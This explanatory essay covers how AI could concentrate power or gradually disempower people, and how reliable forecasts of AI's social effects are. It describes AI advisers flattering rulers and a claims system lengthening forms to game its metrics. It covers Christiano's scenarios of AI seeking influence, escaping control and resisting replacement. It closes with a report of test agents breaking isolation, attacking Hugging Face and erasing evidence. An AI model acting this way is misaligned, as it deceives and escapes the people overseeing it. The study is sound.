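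MacAskill expects AI advisers to make such mistakes much rarer. They would have no career to protect, so they might report a bad harvest honestly. But a ruler who rewarded pleasing answers could train his AI systems to flatter him as his ministers had. Since the systems would all have the same training, he might have no adviser left who would contradict him. In Sharma's data, users gave good ratings to conversations in which they had taken on a false belief, and there is little reason to think dictators would judge their advisers any better.

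Splits inside the ruling group might matter more than mistakes. Caplan writes on Econlib that Orwell greatly underrated conflict between party factions, which Caplan expects to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. Reducing the winning coalition to ten people doesn't remove this danger, since each of them might want to command the machines alone. The danger disappears only if one person has complete control, and then the regime depends on that person staying alive and sane, or on AI systems that can carry on without them.

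Drift in values is harder for a regime to prevent than the storage argument implies. A file can preserve words or a model's parameters perfectly, but somebody still has to apply them to situations their author never imagined. Madison and Hamilton had both defended the Constitution, but in 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Madison thought it didn't, yet as president in 1816 he signed a law creating one. An exact copy of Madison from 1791 might have kept objecting forever, preserving his old judgment better than he did, but it could still have disagreed with an exact copy of Hamilton. A regime also has to choose how much to let its AI systems learn. If they learn freely, their aims may change, and if they hardly learn at all, they may fail when something new happens.

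New technology also tends to spread slowly through large organisations. American factories did not get about half of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920, nearly 40 years after the first central power stations opened. Armies and ministries may take as long to hand their work to machines, and for most of that time anyone plotting to seize power would still need human cooperation. The delay would give legislatures time to decide whom military AI must obey. But it offers less protection over a century, and a plotter would not have to wait until every clerk had been replaced if the police and the army's communications already ran on AI.

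### Would responsible rulers be safer?

Some people see concentrated power as protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that technology may eventually produce something devastating by default, such as a cheap way for one malicious person to start a pandemic that kills billions. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he argues that surveillance of everyone and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason for them becomes. According to the comment, he also discusses the downsides. A milder version of the same reasoning supports giving only vetted users access to the most dangerous AI models.

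Caplan replies that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily prepare the way for a worse one. It is also hard to make sure that whoever holds power is responsible. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. Even decent rulers might get worse, because nobody could make them answer arguments they didn't want to hear.

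Some protection is possible without a single ruler. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing any of them. But such arrangements can leave serious gaps, which a world government might close. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries could respond with sanctions and better defences, but they could not undo a pandemic that had killed billions. A world government could also be impossible to undo, because no one could vote it out if its soldiers and police were all AI.

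## Could people lose influence without anyone seizing it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their society without a coup, and so without plotters they could identify and resist. Companies, governments and the media would hand one task after another to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people had little say in what these institutions did. This could happen even if the AI systems never sought power or disobeyed anyone.

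People can rely on machines without losing power to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people who survive as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where society is going and will never have a realistic way to get it back.

### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on culture. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, after a war that had needed men to fight and women to work in factories. If AI can fill these roles, institutions will have one less reason to look after people.

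Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Plantation owners needed their slaves and treated them terribly, because slaves could not withhold their work. People who aren't needed are also sometimes treated well. Rich democracies, for example, spend a lot on severely disabled people who will never have a job. Someone who thinks good treatment depends on being needed can reply that voters who are themselves needed insist on that spending. But some of it surely comes from decency, and nobody knows how much decency would survive if hardly anyone were needed.

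*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose but are also less able to stop the decline.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy by working and by spending. Workers can strike, and what they buy with their wages determines what firms make. If AI does the work, workers lose both kinds of influence as income moves to the owners of capital. A firm that used to make bicycles for commuters might then earn more by making cooling equipment for data centres. People could still be richer than today while controlling a much smaller share of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs.

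Sharma and colleagues expect people to face competition first from teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later from AI working alone. The teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects their members' values less faithfully. Important work could then drift away from what people value, even while people were still officially doing it.

Culture has also depended on people, because a belief or custom lasts only if people adopt it and pass it on. Ideas that ruin their followers therefore tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, and also talked to each other, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed the people who believed it.

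States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and automated its offices and police, could ignore its citizens with few consequences. Elections might continue, but elected politicians could no longer make many real decisions themselves, because they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says.

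### How one loss leads to another

People usually repair damage in one of these areas by using their influence in another. Voters can regulate a harmful industry, for instance, and customers can boycott a company that the government won't regulate. Kulveit and colleagues worry that influence will weaken in all these areas at once. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising. Looser rules and a friendlier public then let it automate more.

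Losses of influence that reinforce each other can still level off. Suppose every 10 points of influence people lose over the economy cause them to lose 5 over the state, and vice versa. An initial 10-point loss in the economy would then grow to about 13 points and stop. If each 10-point loss caused a 9-point loss in the other area, the initial 10 would grow to about 53. If each caused a loss of 10 or more, people would keep losing influence until they had none. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these effects could be strong enough in reality to make the loss effectively irreversible, but nobody has measured them.

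### A benefits office hands over its work

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes the stages through which an institution might lose control. Imagine a public office that takes ten weeks to decide each claim for housing benefit. It buys an AI system that drafts decisions for clerks to approve, and the wait falls to two days. Claimants are pleased, the minister gets the credit, and other offices buy the same system.

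The clerks approve nearly every draft, so the office stops replacing clerks who retire. The system starts deciding routine claims alone, and later it also handles appeals and writes the guidance. After ten years the guidance is 40,000 pages long. The system applies it easily, but no person has read all of it.

Suppose a new minister wants to be more generous to people who care for sick relatives. Her officials can't tell her what the change would do, so they ask an AI system, which predicts long delays and overspending. The prediction may well be right, and she drops the plan. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example of a company board that overrules its AI, after which the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. Both the minister and the board are free to overrule the AI, but they have good reasons not to.

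Suppose an office uses an AI system to process claims and judges it by its speed, its cost and the number of complaints. The system learns that longer forms discourage people with complicated claims, so it lengthens the forms, although nobody asked it to. None of the three measures counts the people who give up. An official who had refused to adopt the system would have reported worse results than a neighboring office that used it.

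Public agencies have already caused harm of this kind with much simpler technology, and people have managed to stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's yearly income, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. After years of protests, press reports and legal challenges, the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later promised to repay A$721 million. Stopping the scheme took about four years, even though a lawyer could explain what was wrong with it in a sentence.

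### Getting what is easy to measure

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is mainly about the trouble with the office's three figures. Trial and error works well for goals that are quick and easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test which ones help him work out whether he should. Christiano expected AI to make society much better at pursuing easily measured goals than hard-to-measure ones.

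Institutions would then pursue stand-ins for what people want, and these would gradually diverge from what people actually want. For example, police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was changing the world. People would correct these failures for a while, until the corrections became too complicated for anyone to make without AI.

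This happens without AI too. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo met their sales targets by opening millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Outsiders found out, and the bank paid billions of dollars in penalties. Christiano's argument depends on AI making such failures harder to detect. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* says it also assumes that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for AI than for human institutions. The critique's writer doubts that Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about.

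That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2019, because a modern language model can discuss whether a policing policy prevents crime or only hides it. But companies train these models partly on people's approval, which is itself a stand-in for what is good for them.

Christiano described two ways this could end. In one, human reasoning slowly stops affecting where society goes, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the other, some AI systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. A war or cyberattack then makes many automated systems fail together, and people can't regain control. The second is much closer to the usual idea of an AI takeover.

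In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply undo the change. A society that had created something like 100 billion AI workers would have no other way to get its work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. In oil states such as Equatorial Guinea, the rulers have become very rich while many citizens stayed poor. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do most human work would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it. In a later series expanding the essay, he and Rudolf Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off increasingly senior staff. Governments and companies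 that no longer earn their money from people would have little reason to educate or support them.

Drago told the Limitless Podcast that powerful people won't necessarily follow this incentive. The evidence from oil supports his caution. In 2016 Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov reviewed 43 studies of natural resources and economic growth. About 40% of the studies found that resources harmed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit.

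Researchers also disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this comparison didn't separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. When they followed the same countries over many decades, they found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and began to keep most of the money.

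If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the income. AI profits go first to companies, so a government would still have to tax them, and the companies could bargain over what they got in return. What a country was like beforehand also matters. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens generous benefits but little political power.

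The comparison may also understate the danger. Oil money can replace taxes but not workers, so even the Gulf monarchies depend on millions of bus drivers, nurses and other workers, most of them from abroad. AI that replaced those workers would end that dependence too. On the other hand, oil only brings in money, whereas AI could provide teaching and medical advice directly, which would make it much cheaper for an indifferent government to look after people.

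### Many small harms and one shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a single overwhelming event causes a catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario. In it, AI assistants manipulate people, and digital and biological threats make everyone less secure. Surveillance spreads, trust declines, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose rights. Society could survive each harm alone, but together they leave it too weak to absorb a shock.

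Suppose forged videos have taught people to ignore official warnings, and unemployment has left the government short of money. A cyberattack then cuts off the electricity for two weeks. A country without these problems would recover, but this one might not be able to restore order.

The scenario requires the collapse to be irreversible, which is a strong assumption. West Germany and Japan were prosperous democracies within about twenty years of their destruction in the Second World War. But a rich ally helped them, and a worldwide collapse might leave no such ally.

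The four accounts overlap, but they blame different things and end in different places.

| Account | Main cause | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | People permanently lose influence, whether rich, poor or extinct |
| Getting what is measured | AI pursues stand-ins for what people want | Human intentions stop steering society, or automated systems suddenly escape control |
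| Intelligence curse | The powerful earn their income from AI instead of people | A few owners and officials keep power and neglect everyone else |
| Accumulative risk | Many AI harms weaken society together | A shock brings irreversible collapse |

These differences affect which remedies would help. Sharing the profits from AI would weaken the intelligence curse but do nothing about misleading measures of success. Spare generators and paper records would help a country survive a shock but wouldn't give voters more influence over a ministry that was working smoothly.

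### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how societies behave. Both include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, argue about what it means, organise and fight back. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, but he thinks countries will diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

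People may react to superhuman AI before it arrives. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of superhuman AI might provoke a political upheaval that changes how AI develops or stops it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work or their freedom to it.

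In the earlier example, resistance would weaken the links between losses. If protest and regulation reduced the 9-point knock-on loss to 6 points, the initial 10-point loss would grow to about 16 points instead of 53.

His historical examples are less reassuring than they first appear. The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and the government sent in thousands of troops. The farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success, though indirectly. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots became more likely to elect supporters of the 1832 Reform Act, which gave more men the vote. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, because the studios couldn't make new shows without them.

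Resistance is likely to work best while institutions still need people, because a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt because they assume that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain one. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks they will be badly aimed and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would resist early enough. Jedlička himself accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

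### Could AI represent people instead?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that people as a whole would lose out if AI were *aligned*, meaning that it reliably did what the people it served wanted. He argues that when machines do the work, the income goes to the people who own them, and AI could invest their money for them. Machines might produce most films and news, but people would still choose what to watch. Presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

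Kulveit replied in the comments by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Another possibility, from Davidson's notes, is to give every citizen an AI system that represents her political interests. That could help people understand and contest decisions, but the state would still need a reason to listen to them.

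Kulveit also compared future owners of wealth to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that he can't spend. Another commenter objected that kings had not lost their power peacefully, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II had to flee. The objection is good but covers only part of the history. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. The monarch still formally has the power to refuse, but it became useless without any single event that took it away.

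A co-author of the paper answered that competition could defeat even well-informed leaders. A ruler might accept a bargain that kept him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to his AI, and rivals who refused could fall behind within that time. Ownership may not protect ordinary people much either. Few of them can buy into private AI companies, and people without wages have nothing to fall back on if they lose their savings. But another commenter pointed out that restrictions on investing apply to AI systems too, so they favour rich people over poor people rather than AI systems over humans.

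Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most people would. He accepts that markets, politics and culture could together cause most people to lose influence, even if no elite intended it. The result would look like the concentration of power that coups could bring, except that the people holding power would not have broken any law.

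He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours grants that a happy society run by benevolent machines might look like a utopia. But anyone who thinks, as Mill did, that exercising judgment is part of a good life would still count handing over those decisions as a loss. Zvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that solving the technical problem of alignment is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do with the solution.

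Davidson thinks that because people would lose influence slowly, they could wait and respond to problems as they appear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle to notice before people have given up their authority. Whether waiting would work depends on whether anyone can measure the decline.

### What can be observed now

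The simplest indicators measure how much AI does. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital, the share of popular content that AI writes, and how complicated laws are becoming. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects such indicators for the economy, culture and other areas.

AI already helps produce a large share of some kinds of text and music. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had written or substantially changed about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, and up to 24% in companies' releases. In November 2025 the music service Deezer reported that AI had made 34% of the new tracks it received each day, but these accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. This supports Davidson's point that producing culture is not the same as having an audience.

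The amount of work AI does can also be a misleading measure of how much influence people have lost. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. But a councillor had decided what the law should do, and his colleagues could have voted against it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that people who use AI for all their programming may be more powerful as a result, and recommends adding interviews and other social research to figures on adoption.

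*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a person's influence by their *empowerment*, which is how much information their actions carry about what happens next. If a tenant has four equally likely options and each leads to a different result, her choice carries 2 bits. If her landlord's AI assistant changes things so that the four options lead to only two results, her choice carries 1 bit, and if they all lead to the same result, it carries none. A measure that counted only the results that were still possible could miss this loss, because the landlord might still be able to bring about all four.

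*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser with what she can still expect to achieve after relying on one, judged by her original goals. If the first is worth 60 points to her and the second 45, she has lost 15. The paper does not cover the possibility that the adviser changes her goals, which is the main worry about culture, and leaves it for later research. Both measures suit individuals with a known set of options, and it is unclear how to apply them to a whole country.

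A more practical method, used by political scientists, is to check whether governments do what people want. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes to US policy with surveys of public opinion. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' wishes had almost no effect on which changes were adopted. Critics found that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about nine questions in ten, and that each side won roughly half the time when they disagreed. Researchers could repeat this kind of study in countries that automate their governments at different speeds, to see whether public opinion loses its effect sooner where AI does more of the government's work. But the original study needed two decades of decisions, so a rapid loss of influence might be complete before a new study could detect it.

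## How far can AI's effects on society be predicted?

Forecasts of a permanent dictatorship, a vanishing labour share and a slow loss of human influence concern societies decades from now. How much weight they deserve depends on how well people have predicted social change in the past and on whether AI makes it harder to predict.

### Why social forecasts go wrong

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. History depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. Someone in 1900 who could describe a nuclear reactor well enough to predict its effects would already have discovered how to split the atom.

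Popper acknowledged that his argument applies only as far as new knowledge affects events, and that it allows conditional predictions, for example, that a cap on rents will reduce the number of flats to let. People can also foresee that a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be. But his argument matters more if AI systems speed up research, because more of what shapes the next twenty years will then be knowledge that nobody has yet.

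Even without new discoveries, actions have results that nobody planned. The sociologist Robert K. Merton discussed several causes in 1936. People may not know enough, may assume that what worked before will work again, or may want the immediate result so much that they ignore later ones. Programmers switched from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT because they wanted quicker answers. Activity on Stack Overflow fell as a result, which neither they nor OpenAI intended.

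Merton added that a public forecast can change what it predicts. Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. In Merton's account, socialists who spread this prediction helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process. A warning that AI will destroy labour's share of income could likewise help prevent that outcome by persuading voters to tax the gains. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If students hear that AI will replace programmers and study something else, firms that can't find programmers will have to rely on AI. These effects make a forecaster's record hard to judge even afterwards. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have prevented the disaster because they were warned.

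Small differences can also grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Within a few simulated months, the new weather looked nothing like the old. If an error doubles every year, an error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten years, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten years. Small differences don't always grow in societies. When a bakery closes, another usually opens, and people can still buy bread. But a bank run or a fashion can start from something tiny.

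Research helps with only some of these problems. It can reduce ignorance about side effects, but it extends forecasts only slightly further because errors keep growing, and forecasters can't use it to learn what someone else will discover in 2050.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

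Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer only in 1974, when households all over the world already had refrigerators and spray cans that contained them. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. So a harmful technology can be controlled even after it is in wide use, though in this case it helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes.

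AI models are fairly easy to change because developers replace them every few months anyway, although nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The habits people form around models are harder to change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many of them protested. A ministry that had replaced its clerks with AI, or a profession that had stopped training beginners, would find it much harder to go back to working without it.

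Some effects of AI show up early, so the choice in Collingridge's dilemma can be less stark than it looks. Researchers could measure the fall in Stack Overflow posts within six months of ChatGPT's release, though they couldn't tell from it what would happen to programmers' knowledge in twenty years.

### Hit songs and children's lives

In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same social process eight times. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

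Different songs came first in different worlds, even though every world had the same songs and much the same kind of visitors. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing the counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

In all eight worlds, though, downloads were more unequal than among the people who chose independently. A forecaster could have predicted that a few songs would take a large share without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone forecasting AI's effects may have good reasons to expect a few firms to dominate a market but be unable to name them.

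Choosing free songs on a website is very different from taking part in a national economy, and even in the song experiments some outcomes corrected themselves. In a later experiment with about 12,000 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed rankings, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered.

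Salganik and other colleagues also tested whether plentiful data makes individual lives predictable. The Fragile Families study had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of 4,242 American families, from a child's birth to age nine. In a challenge whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams used this data to predict six things about each family when the child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

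The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

The teams used the methods of 2017, and 4,242 families are not many for training a program, so newer methods with more data might do better. The teams were also predicting outcomes for individuals, who are harder to predict than large groups. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash next year, but not which ones. This gives some hope of predicting AI's average effect on millions of people, but less of predicting how a particular government would respond to mass unemployment, because there is no large group of similar governments to average over.

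### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or a few famous failures. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and a proper experiment takes at least ten years.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts in the 1980s. In his main project, experts often struggled to beat simple rules when they predicted politics up to five years ahead. He also asked some of them about the next 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those longer forecasts, which date from 1988 and 1997. They covered two things that change slowly, which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move.

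They measured error by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

| Average error over 25 years | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Giving every case the average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Educated generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
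| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons well. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. One of the 1997 forecasters thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists were no better than generalists at predicting border changes, though both groups beat the simple rules. Errors also grew with time about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

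The difference is probably because building a bomb takes a government years of visible work, whereas a war or a sudden collapse can move a border. The average-rate rule also had an unfair advantage, since it used the true rate of change, which nobody knew beforehand.

This is a small amount of evidence against the view that no political forecast can hold up for decades. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and only 15 of the forecasters were specialists in nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues say that they posed easy questions in a calm period of history. The 1997 specialists had put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, against the generalists' 18%. A war would have made the specialists look worse than the generalists, regardless of their expertise. If AI makes the next 25 years less calm, forecasts will probably do worse than these did.

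### The record on AI's abilities

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

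The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individually, they predicted no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these questions was not correlated with their views of the long-run risks, so we can't yet use the results to judge whose opinion about 2100 to trust. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert on its AI panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

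People who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what happened by the end of 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
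| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, problems from hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly close, but revenue was almost double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast level. The comparison makes the test forecasts look slightly better than they were, because scores can't exceed 100%, while revenue has no upper limit. The survey also gave people an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI thinks they would have guessed too low even with the right one.

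Other forecasts have been too bold. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes month by month how AI automates its own development and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), members of the same team judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. These estimates depend on the graders' choices. In the first exercise, different ways of averaging the same predictions gave figures from 58% to 84%.

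Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is also valuable, even if the story is unlikely. A scenario with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being right on all of them, but it can still serve as a yardstick for how fast things are going.

One older forecast went wrong where Popper's argument would suggest, in the part that depended on ideas nobody had yet had. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy by projecting spending on computers, their price and the efficiency of AI methods. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post, she was close on spending and price. But she assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, and he puts the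 true figure at 200%. Over five years, methods would become less than four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

Forecasts of general AI have sometimes moved later even while systems passed individual tests earlier than expected. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, gave an expected date of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version, both later than its forecasts in early 2025. The *AI 2027* team also lengthened its timelines during 2025. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a system can win a mathematics medal and still be unable to run an office. Some of it comes from the wording of the questions. The weaker Metaculus question requires a single system to meet several criteria, including passing a conversation test like the one used in a now-discontinued contest, so the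 date depends partly on whether anyone holds such a test.

### Forecasts of what people would do

Predicting what a system can do is different from predicting what people will do with it, and the three worries are mostly about people. Very few forecasts of AI's social effects are precise enough and old enough to check. Those that are make a mixed record:

- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.
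- In 2021 Kokotajlo published his expectations for AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, but that the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear. The blog belongs to Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, so it is a friendly judge.
- *AI 2027* was right that the first general AI agents would struggle to find many users. Its biggest error in the later grading was about how much the public would care about AI, though the graders wonder whether they picked a bad survey question to measure it. The national mobilisation that it predicted in China by mid-2026 had apparently not happened either.

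The forecast about propaganda is the most instructive of those that failed. Kokotajlo was right to expect AI to become persuasive, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues it was more persuasive than champion debaters. But a propagandist also has to get strangers to read or talk to the system, and most of the persuasive effect fades afterwards. Second Thoughts, another blog, quotes one of the *AI 2027* team as admitting that AI propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

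A long-run forecast can be right about how much richer people will become but wrong about how they will use that wealth. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high and people would work about 15 hours a week. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now four to six times its 1930 level, within his predicted range, but most full-time employees still work well over 30 hours a week.

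These cases don't prove that social forecasts are always worse, because people remember striking failures and nobody has scored a fair sample of forecasts about AI and society. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did worse on social effects because they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, better measurement would help, though less where the outcome depends on a political reaction that hasn't begun.

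### When agents surprised their makers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, an example of unforeseen group behaviour. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other despite measures to keep them isolated, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that agents tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions.

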